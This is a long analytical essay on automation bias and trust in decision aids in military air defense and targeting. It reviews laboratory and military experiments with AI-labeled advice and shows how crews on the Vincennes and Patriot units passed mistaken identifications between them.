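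Later experiments by Mary Dzindolet's group seem to contradict this. In one, students chose whether to be rewarded for their own correct answers or the aid's. Most chose their own, even after learning that the aid had made fewer mistakes. In a 2003 paper, the group reported that people trusted an aid at first but came to distrust even a good one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it.

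These experiments measured different behaviors. Someone can prefer their own judgment when asked to choose between it and an aid's, and still let the aid's answer influence what they see in a blurry photograph. An army that surveyed its gunners' opinions of a device might therefore conclude that they were skeptical of it, even if they followed it closely in use.

In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid is. Their 24 participants shot at figures in a simulation, using a weapon fitted with a device for identifying friendly soldiers. The device recognized friends with working transponders but labeled everyone else "unknown," including friends with broken equipment. Targets labeled "unknown" were enemies 67 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in another. Half of the participants were told the figure.

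Participants who knew how reliable the "unknown" response was adjusted better, becoming more willing to fire on an "unknown" when the response was more reliable. The others had to learn the difference in reliability from experience. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes later work by Jamieson on software that detects targets without a transponder. The software improved soldiers' shooting, particularly when they knew how far to trust it.

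The Patriot crews had no such figure. One might have made them more cautious, but a single number could also have misled them, because the share of missile symbols that are false depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. A useful figure would have to change with how many of each a crew could expect that day.

An aid can also reduce mistaken shots without making soldiers miss more enemies. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* compared a rifle-mounted device at 100 and 60 percent reliability under different levels of visibility in an infantry experiment. Both visibility and reliability affected how many friendly targets participants shot at, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected the number of enemies missed. However, the published degrees of freedom suggest only 12 participants, so the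 experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate increase in missed enemies.

### The reliability paradox

As an aid becomes more reliable, the people supervising it tend to become worse at catching its remaining errors. Researchers often call this the reliability paradox. In Rovira's experiment, wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more, relative to wrong information, when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. People get less practice at finding errors in a reliable aid, and checking it usually seems a waste of effort.

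A more reliable aid can be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose two aids each label 10,000 tracks. The first makes 1,000 mistakes and its operators catch 70 percent of them, leaving 300. The second makes ten and its operators catch one, leaving nine. The second system is much safer, but its operators contribute almost nothing to that safety. A military that adopts the second aid should not assume that its crews will still catch 70 percent of the errors.

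*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested how accurately 127 participants could decide whether a signal was present, with and without an aid. The researchers compared their accuracy with that of an ideal strategy for combining the person's judgment with the aid's advice. Participants always fell short of the ideal because they relied on the aid too little, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

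Ignoring an aid at random on some trials lowers accuracy more when the aid is more reliable. Suppose a person working alone is right 75 percent of the time and follows the aid on a random four trials out of five. If the aid is right 80 percent of the time, the person scores 79 percent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 75), one point below what they would get by always following it. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time, the person scores 91 percent, four points below.

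The same person still follows 80 percent of the better aid's mistakes. They therefore trust it too much on the few trials when it is wrong and too little on the many when it is right. Telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, would reduce one error but increase the other, as changing a ship captain's threshold for firing would. To reduce both, they would need evidence of which answers to doubt.

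Experiments that examine only an aid's failures can detect when people follow bad advice, but not when they reject good advice. Skitka's wrong instructions, for instance, tested only whether students would follow bad advice. This limitation probably explains some of the literature's emphasis on over-trust.

### Findings that later work has revised

Some of the older results have not held up well. In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported, from experiments with a simulated pasteurizing plant, that operators used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it. Lee and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 and got patterns inconsistent with the original, according to *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. This weakens the case for using a trust questionnaire to predict what a crew will do, though one failed replication does not prove that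 trust has no effect on monitoring.

Researchers have also found that people reject an aid that gives false alarms more readily than one that misses events. One possible explanation is that people tend to agree with an aid that shares their own bias, so a cautious baggage screener might accept an aid that often sounds the alarm. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, tested this with a simulated screening task and did not find this tendency.

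The finding about recommendations has better support, but it may not apply everywhere. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made failures more damaging, especially when the machine chose an action instead of only supplying information. Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for this trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Experienced operators with detailed displays may be better protected than students using a joystick. Realistic simulators may also miss a real effect because they can test only small numbers of crews.

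Reviewers have also moved away from excessive trust as the main explanation. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies, mostly of newer AI systems, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that the difficulty of checking an answer and the user's expertise also matter. They cite earlier work showing that automation bias can occur when a person has only one task, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey had found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. The two findings may be compatible, since checking a single answer can be demanding enough to overload someone, but it is hard to tell because Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing.

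Romeo and Conti recommend getting users to verify answers for themselves. Skitka's research with students shows that telling people to verify is not enough, so checking probably has to be easy or unavoidable. For example, a weapon's software could require an operator to enter a track's altitude before it accepted an order to fire. That would take time, and operators under pressure might learn to type the number without thinking.

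Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests the user's attitude is at fault. Organizations then respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. This fits the Tornado shootdown, where even a more skeptical crew would have had no wider air picture to consult.

### From student volunteers to weapons crews

Many of the participants in these experiments were students who lost nothing if they were wrong. Military experience can also change the results. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants in the same simulation perceived the situation differently and made different decisions. This does not show that soldiers are less prone to automation bias, and the results from the 747 pilots give reason not to assume that professionals are immune.

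Failures are also much more frequent in the laboratory than in service. Skitka's students spent about 67 minutes flying and had 12 aid failures, about one every five and a half minutes. An air defense operator might go years without seeing a comparable one. If the reliability paradox holds at such low rates, operators would catch a smaller share of failures than the students did. But an officer who knows that a mistake could kill 290 people has a much stronger reason to check. These experiments don't show which effect is larger, so the 65 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a real crew would follow a wrong recommendation.

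The students also had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew that the gauges were always right. Real crews seldom have such an easy way to catch a mistake, and neither Patriot crew in 2003 had one it could use in time.

Most of the experiments tested people working alone. Skitka tested pairs, but they were students doing a simple task, whereas a ship's captain may depend on reports from several trained specialists.

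The experiments are also much less informative about scenario fulfillment, because in them the aid was wrong and the other instruments were right. On the Vincennes, the small readouts at the operators' consoles showed the correct altitude, but the crew already expected an attack. To reproduce the crew's error, an experimenter would have to lead participants to expect an attack, show them correct data that contradicted that expectation, and record what they reported to one another.

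## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and civilians given AI recommendations

Since 2022, researchers have run versions of these laboratory tests in which they tell participants the advice comes from AI. Several of these studies recruited soldiers or trainee officers. The advice usually still follows a script, so the results show how people treat advice labeled "AI," not how well current systems identify targets.

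### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an airplane and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed them what to look for in the wings and tail. They practiced five times with no time limit, learning after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see all of the airplane clearly.

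After most answers, a supposed team member gave advice and the participant could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right, for eight combinations in all. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

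Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least background switched about 20 percent of the time, those near the average about 25 percent, and those with the most about 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, novices distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and experts use it sensibly.

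A switching rate is weak evidence for that, because about half the advice was right. If a participant's first answer is right half the time, the AI will contradict it in half of the rounds and be correct in half of those. A participant who accepts every good correction and rejects every bad one switches in 25 percent of rounds and finishes with 75 percent of answers right. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the AI disagrees also switches in 25 percent of rounds, but finishes with only 50 percent right.

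An appendix to the paper has better evidence, based on cases where people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, on an adviser's suggestion. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. That fits the idea that knowledge of AI helps people choose which advice to take.

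Some switches may have had nothing to do with the advice. People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, and the group without advice answered only once, so its answers can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform this task differently from the military personnel who would do it. Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 percent.

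Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and they treated human and AI advisers about equally. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them, but the description of an adviser had no bearing on whether its advice was right. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so every adviser was no better than chance. Perfectly calibrated participants would have ignored them all, though none of the participants had the feedback needed to discover this.

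The first two rows of the table show the paper's two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where they could have checked it against the guide. The third row is a rough estimate from other numbers in the paper.

| Easier rounds counted | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
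| Rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right | about 35% | about 10% |

All three rows are based on the same mistakes. The first row divides them by all AI-advised rounds, including those in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. If half of the civilians' 1,592 rounds had wrong advice, the rate in those rounds was 143 ÷ 796, or 18.0 percent. The published figure is 18.2 percent because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and other differences.

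The second row is more useful for judging how people respond to a wrong recommendation, because the figures in the first row depend on how often the experimenters made the AI wrong. If the AI had been wrong once in 100 rounds and each wrong recommendation had been just as persuasive, the 9.0 percent would have fallen to about 0.2 percent.

Even the second row includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. During practice, civilians were right 52 percent of the time and cadets 77 percent. If they were right as often in the easier rounds, civilians gave up a right answer in about 35 percent of the rounds in which the AI wrongly challenged it, and cadets in about 10 percent.

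### People who were already right

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 45.1 percent of the civilians' rounds and 44.4 percent of the cadets'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect.

The paper describes limiting this test to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis appears to have also included rounds in which the AI agreed. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the expected number of AI-advised rounds is 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560. The reported total of 1,592 is too close to that for the many rounds of agreement to have been left out. The cadets' total of 516 is likewise close to the expected 524.

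The paper defines following advice as switching to match it. A participant who correctly called an airplane friendly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as rejecting correct advice. If half the advice was correct, the 718 "averse" civilian rounds would be 90 percent of all rounds with correct advice. That is hard to believe unless many of those participants had been right from the start.

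If so, the 45 percent figure is not a rate of aversion, and comparing it with the 9.0 percent for automation bias does not show which problem is more common. Cadets and civilians may also really differ despite the apparent tie, because cadets were right more often to begin with.

Practice scores again allow a rough estimate of how often participants refused a correction. Of about 796 civilian rounds with correct advice, the first answer would have been wrong in 382. Participants accepted the correction in 78 of these (796 − 718) and refused it in the other 304, or 80 percent. For the cadets, the first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of 258 rounds, and they refused the correction in about 30, or half. By this estimate, cadets would have been less averse to AI advice than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had originally predicted.

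The cadet estimate depends heavily on how many rounds happened to have right advice. With 12 more or 12 fewer such rounds, it could be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent. Recounting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a wrong first answer would resolve this uncertainty. Another limitation, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone who keeps an answer may be confident in it and not distrust the AI.

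### Why the cadets did better

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often does not depend on the aversion count. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI, and West Point had made humans and machines its theme for that academic year.

But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, and neither did trust in AI, practice scores, age or sex. Cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but it does not directly support the idea that knowing about AI protected them.

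Effort is another possible explanation. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing, although they had a guide and unlimited time. Cadets received a small bonus toward their course grade for completing the survey, and identifying aircraft is clearly relevant to their future work. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

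Participants in the West Point study saw a short statement that an algorithm had identified the airplane as friendly or enemy. Defense One (2026) described their error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot," but they could not question the algorithm or ask for reasons, and it did not write fluent explanations as a chatbot does.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study found evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision support system used in real targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians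 and their property).

Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader who commented on Schneier's post said the second experiment showed three items of source data for each strike.

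Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and argues that lawyers and ethicists have too often assumed that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that an "AI" label makes military personnel more compliant. It is weaker evidence about rubber-stamping, because it compares two sources of information and officers may trust both too much.

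Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 proposed strikes when the information comes from people and 70 when it comes from AI, but only 50 of the strikes are justified. The officers are warier of the AI but still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes. Their extra caution would be aversion in the strict sense only if following the AI would have led to better decisions.

The effect of the added detail is also open to two readings. According to the abstract, it led to "more thoughtful evaluations," and officers who can see why a system chose a target can judge the choice better. But detail can also reassure people without helping them find mistakes. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Researchers could test the two readings by including some targets whose source data contradict the recommendation. If the detail makes officers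 more thoughtful, they should approve fewer of those strikes and more of the sound ones.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. An Australian team had tested trainee officers with wrong AI labels about eight months earlier, in August and September 2024. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe 81 trainees who played the operator of a remotely controlled gun protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the team, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

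The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect boxes and captions like those produced by object-recognition software. Participants could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The published coefficients imply that, in the sharper footage, participants were right about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, meaning they shot roughly seven in ten of the people carrying cameras. The decision in those camera clips was hard enough that correct labels could have helped substantially. In the other set of clips, participants were right about 95 percent of the time, so the labels could hardly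 have improved their decisions.

The study was too small to show that labels never matter. For the rifle and camera clips, its margin of error was wide enough that a correct label could have raised the odds of a right decision by as much as half. Dobos and colleagues caution against assuming that such tools would have no effect in battle.

They suggest that participants ignored the labels partly because they had been warned in the briefing that the labels could be wrong. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves to what they read in a caption.

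### A robot's opinion about whom to kill

A similar warning did not have that effect in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. Civilians took part in a simulation of drone warfare. They briefly saw images of possible targets, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider.

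The robot's recommendations were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision most of the time, which made them considerably less accurate than they had been on their own. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a more humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive.

Both experiments involved simulated killing and advice of doubtful quality, but the Australian trainees could see the stranger on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had glimpsed. People who are unsure of a memory have good reason to welcome a second opinion, but these participants gave too much weight to one they knew might be wrong.

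### Surveys of what officers think of AI

Other researchers have asked military personnel about AI without testing how they use it. Paul Lushenko surveyed American officers about imaginary AI-enabled weapons, varying features such as the amount of human oversight. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* presents the results as the first experimental evidence on military attitudes of trust in human–machine teaming. Officers weighed the danger to civilians and soldiers against mission success, and stronger regulation, especially international regulation, increased their trust. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko's work, some of it on cadets and written with Robert Sparrow, as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it.

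These surveys are evidence against the claim that officers admire machines uncritically. They can help an army predict which systems its officers will welcome.

As with Skitka's students, though, stated opinions were a poor guide to behavior in the aircraft task. Participants rated statements about AI, such as that it is dangerous, exciting or more accurate than people, and their combined scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Cadets as a group doubted that AI was more accurate than people, and they followed less wrong advice than civilians, who tended to think it was. But within each group, a person's opinion of AI did little to predict that person's mistakes.

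### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers with the truth, the Israeli team compared AI with human sources, and the Australian team compared clips with and without labels. The same officer could look biased toward AI in one experiment and averse to it in another. For example, an officer who follows 30 percent of wrong advice from AI and 40 percent of wrong advice from colleagues makes automation errors but still trusts people more than AI.

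That example also raises the question of how much automation contributes to these errors. Cadets in the aircraft task responded about equally to human and AI advisers. They might have made most of the same mistakes if a sergeant had told them the wrong answer. If so, better advice on dealing with AI would help less than practice in defending a sound judgment against any challenge.

Whether people answer before or after seeing advice may also matter. In the aircraft task and Holbrook's experiments, they answered first. Committing to an answer makes a person look at the evidence, and may make them reluctant to back down. A reviewer who sees a recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend and may never form one. For example, a coastguard officer who had judged a boat harmless before the software flagged it would have something to weigh against the flag, unlike a colleague who first saw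 the boat inside a red box. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore find less automation bias than the same people would show at work. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the advice before they answer and the other half afterwards.

High stakes seem to make people warier of AI in some settings. The Israeli personnel preferred human sources most strongly when more civilians were at risk, and Shereshevsky cites other research showing that people hesitate to rely on machines for risky decisions. But Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, and most deferred to the AI. Trained personnel may take an imaginary strike more seriously than civilians do, or they may have had better information to rely on.

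Time pressure should make people more likely to accept the aid's answer, since accepting it is quicker than checking it. Participants in the aircraft task were about three percentage points more likely to switch their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits, but they also hid more of the airplane and always came last, so time pressure, poorer evidence and fatigue could each have contributed. Neither the aircraft task nor the Australian simulation lasted long enough to reproduce the pressure of a night with hundreds of targets.

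Ten or 12 decisions are also too few for habits to form. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to use it, even when it forecasts better than a person. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The same soldier might react in both ways over time, starting out impressed, losing faith after the first obvious mistake, and growing careless if the system then works well for a year. The aircraft task could capture only the first stage, because participants received no feedback on the AI's advice.

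The most consistent difference between the experiments is whether people could check the advice for themselves. Holbrook's participants could not look again at the marked image, and usually gave in. The Australian trainees could see the stranger and relied on what they saw. Israeli personnel who saw more of the underlying data stopped treating AI information differently from human information. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

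Seeing the evidence is also not enough. The civilians in the aircraft task had a guide to every feature they needed and still did little better than chance in practice. The Australian trainees relied on what they saw and shot most of the people carrying cameras. A reviewer who looks at the source data can correct a machine only if they interpret the data better than the machine does, at least in the cases where the machine fails.

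## How crews share a wrong picture: simulator and field studies of teams

The participants in these AI experiments saw the airplane, video clip or strike data themselves, but a warship's captain often knows only what other people say about a display. On the Vincennes, a judgment about an aircraft could start with the identification supervisor, pass to the tactical information coordinator and the officers running air defense, and reach Captain Rogers through his air-defense adviser. Anyone along the way could leave something out, especially a qualifier such as "possible."

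### How "possible F-14" became "F-14"

The US Department of Defense record shows how the description of Flight 655 changed as it passed between people:

| Local time | Who described the aircraft, and where | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Radar operator, in the ship's computer | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 10:20 | Identification supervisor, to all stations on the internal voice circuit | Possible F-14 |
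| 10:20 | Another crew member, on the large screen | F-14 |
| 10:20 to 10:21 | Air-defense adviser, to the task force commander | Iranian F-14 |
| 10:22 | Radio operator, in a warning on the military frequency | Iranian F-14 |
| 10:57 | Task force, in a report after the shootdown | Iranian F-14, kill confirmed |
| 18:15 | Task force, in a later report | Probable F-14 |

By the last report, the task force had learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. The doubt had disappeared within a minute, and it returned almost eight hours later because of news from outside the ship.

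Not everyone on the Vincennes used the new label. At 10:22, one operator was warning an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency while another was warning an "unknown aircraft" on the civilian one. The second operator may have been using the usual wording for civilian pilots, but nobody is known to have asked why the two warnings described the same aircraft differently.

It is also unclear how firmly the identification supervisor spoke. Fogarty found that he reported a possible F-14. General Crist wrote in his endorsement that the supervisor said the aircraft "breaks as F-14," which Crist called a positive, authoritative identification. If Crist was right, the doubt was lost before anyone relayed the report. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, notes that the ship taped its radio circuits but not its internal voice circuits, so the exchanges inside the room are known only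 from testimony.

The task force commander could not correct the F-14 label because he had no usable real-time data link to the Vincennes. He agreed to the engagement partly because the ship had identified the aircraft as an F-14, which was a guess by Rogers's own crew.

Repetition can make a guess seem certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer thinks an aircraft is equally likely to be an F-14 or something else. The officer's ship then receives an IFF reply that is four times as likely to come from an F-14. The odds that the aircraft is an F-14 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The officer hears the supervisor announce the reply, sees "F-14" on the large screen and hears the adviser say "F-14." If the officer treats these as three separate pieces of evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 percent. But all three came from one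 reply, so the chance of a mistake is still one in five. The officer could avoid this error by asking each person how they knew.

### Why corrections did not get through

The Navy had reserved the internal circuit for six positions, including the captain and the tactical information coordinator. On 3 July, operators from at least six other stations were also using it or its backup, and the crew had to switch between the two as the sound got worse. Operators knew the standard procedure for calling a particular person but did not always follow it. The coordinator testified that he took "every open shot" to keep the senior officers informed about the aircraft. This made sense on a busy circuit, but it also meant that the officers heard his mistaken reports of a descent more often than anything that contradicted them.

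Captain Rogers raised his hand in response to Lieutenant Montford's suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial, but he did not assign anyone to check it. Crowe found that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. It would have been more useful for Rogers to order one person to compare the aircraft's altitude and IFF code with those of an airliner.

A similar message was lost on the USS Sides. One crew member recalled that he and a colleague had told their tactical action officer that the aircraft was a regular airline flight, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The loss did less harm there because the Sides was not preparing to fire.

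Rogers had also reorganized his crew before the deployment reached the Gulf. He moved air defense away from its usual coordinator and relied instead on an experienced officer sitting beside him. The less experienced officer who filled the coordinator's post on 3 July had learned the job by doing it and had not finished formal qualification. Crist thought this removed a check on reports from the operators. The adviser beside Rogers was also busy reporting both the air and surface battles to the task force by radio. Fogarty thought the tactical information coordinator saw the less experienced officer as a weak leader and began to take the lead himself.

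Crist wrote that Rogers practiced command by negation, in which subordinates carry on unless the captain objects. This resembles management by exception, with people in place of the machine. It saves the captain's time but works only if he can tell when to object, and Rogers got most of his information about the aircraft from the people he was supervising.

Dotterway blames the shootdown mainly on a lack of negative feedback, meaning a response that corrects a system when it drifts off course. An officer who answered "descending" with "my display shows it climbing" would have provided that feedback. Dotterway uses this to argue that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed, but the two explanations are compatible, because stress may make crew members less likely to question one another.

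### Five witnesses or one

Rogers objected that five people at five consoles could hardly have misread the same aircraft in the same way. In his memoir, which Roberts quotes, he says the Navy medical team called such a shared misperception "highly implausible" and pointed out that some of the crew had been in combat before and most knew the equipment well.

That argument is strong only if the five reached their conclusions separately. If each operator has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a climb as a descent, the chance that all five do so independently is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the first operator has the same chance of error but reports the reading aloud, and each of the other four has an even chance of accepting it. The chance that all five wrongly agree on a descent is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160.

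Crowe raised this doubt himself, noting that three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief in a descent but that it was not clear they had reached it independently. The medical team's point still has some force, because the operators had their own displays and could have checked. But they shared reports, and later shared memories of the falling wreck, so five matching accounts are much weaker evidence than five separate readings would be.

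### Patriot crews

A Patriot control station normally has a crew of three: the tactical control officer, an enlisted assistant at a second console and a communications operator. A report passes through fewer people than on a cruiser, but fewer people can question it. In 2003, some crews also had little experience.

Much of the information sharing in a Patriot unit happens between vans. The isolated crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance of hearing a different view, while the units in the F/A-18 shootdown reinforced one another's reports. If the same interference caused those reports, the battalion center counted one error twice, much as an officer might when three colleagues repeat the same mistaken "F-14" identification. A better communications link helps only if it carries independent information or shows each crew where a report came from.

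These accounts come from accident inquiries, not comparisons of different crews, so they cannot show whether a fourth person in the van, or three more experienced people, would have made a mistaken launch less likely.

### Whether a second person catches the machine's mistakes

Skitka's flight simulation compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, though on a much simpler task, and found that a second student did not reduce errors. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

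Before the experiment, there were reasons to expect an effect in either direction. People often perform familiar tasks better when someone else is present. But they may put in less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

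If the two students in a pair had watched independently, they should have missed far fewer events than one student alone. A student who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31 percent. Two independent watchers would both miss only about 10 percent (0.31 × 0.31), or roughly 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind and the spread in scores that Skitka reports, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.7 events, so the experiment would very probably have detected a fall from 1.85 to 0.6 but could have missed a small improvement.

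The setup may have limited what the second student could do. The "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time. Real crews have similar distractions, but unlike two students who have just met, they train together and have assigned duties.

Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots working in two-person crews in a related NASA simulation. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot helped. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published results from the same student experiment, not a replication, in *The International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. They reported that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

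A second person would probably help more if they had a separate source of information or had to form an opinion before hearing the first person's. Skitka tested neither arrangement.

### The Navy's TADMUS experiments

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Office of Naval Research began a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. For about nine years, its researchers studied how to train and equip the crews of combat information centers. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski describe the program's simulator, a room with six computer workstations that imitated a ship's consoles.

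In baseline tests, experienced officers worked through demanding peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues concluded in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) that the Navy's existing systems did not serve these officers well. Because the officers in the tests were not under fire, this supports the view that the Vincennes crew's displays were part of the problem.

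The researchers then built a display with six parts. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) write in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that it was meant to reduce mismatches between how people think and how the equipment presents information. Some parts helped officers recognize a familiar pattern, as in Klein's model of expert decisions. Others laid out the evidence for and against each explanation of what an aircraft was doing. For Flight 655, such a display might have listed the unanswered warnings on one side and the steady climb on the other, so that an officer would have had to look at the climb before dismissing it.

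Team training tried to improve what people told one another. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe a version that takes about five and a half hours:

1. Each student spends two and a half hours on computer lessons about making decisions with too much work and ambiguous evidence.
2. The team spends half an hour learning to recognize good and bad teamwork, using a video and examples.
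3. The team runs a simulated air-defense scenario while observers record what its members do and say.
4. An instructor replays the scenario, pausing at the hard decisions, and asks the team to identify its own mistakes. This is called team self-correction.
5. The team runs another scenario, and this time the student playing the captain leads the discussion.

The replay also shows junior members what the captain can see, which helps them judge what to report. In the scenarios, for example, the rules require the crew to check that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before sending a warning. In the Gulf, a hostile aircraft may be close enough to fire while still inside that airspace, and inexperienced students often mishandle this situation.

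By 1999 the researchers had tested the training mostly on teams of three or five, and the display on pairs playing the captain and tactical action officer. Johnston and colleagues write that both had improved performance under stress, but do not give the size of the improvement in their summary. In one training experiment, teaching teams to adapt and coordinate significantly changed their performance, but there was no conclusive evidence that the level of stress in the scenarios did. The simulated stress may have been too mild to affect performance, so this result is weak evidence of how a crew would perform in a real gun battle.

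The program's last experiment was to combine the display and the training. Researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, using four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The participants, experienced officers on a six-month Navy course, filled the same kinds of posts as the men who had handled Flight 655, from identification supervisor to captain. Four teams had completed the experiment by June 1999.

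Eight teams in each group is a small sample, even though it requires 96 officers. With groups of that size, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations, which would mean the average trained team did better than about 93 percent of untrained teams. A smaller improvement could be worth having at sea and still go undetected. If the trained teams did better, the main comparison also could not show whether the display or the training was responsible. Five earlier teams that had used only the display could help separate the two effects, but that group was even smaller.

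Scoring was also difficult. Trained raters noted whether and when a team took each expected action, and graded its communication, information exchange, leadership and mutual support. Johnston and colleagues say that getting the raters to agree was a major challenge, so they rewrote the scoring form and retrained the raters. The teams' training also taught the kind of behavior that the raters looked for. A trained team could therefore earn a better teamwork score without getting better at telling an airliner from a fighter, so the timing and accuracy of its decisions are more informative than that score.

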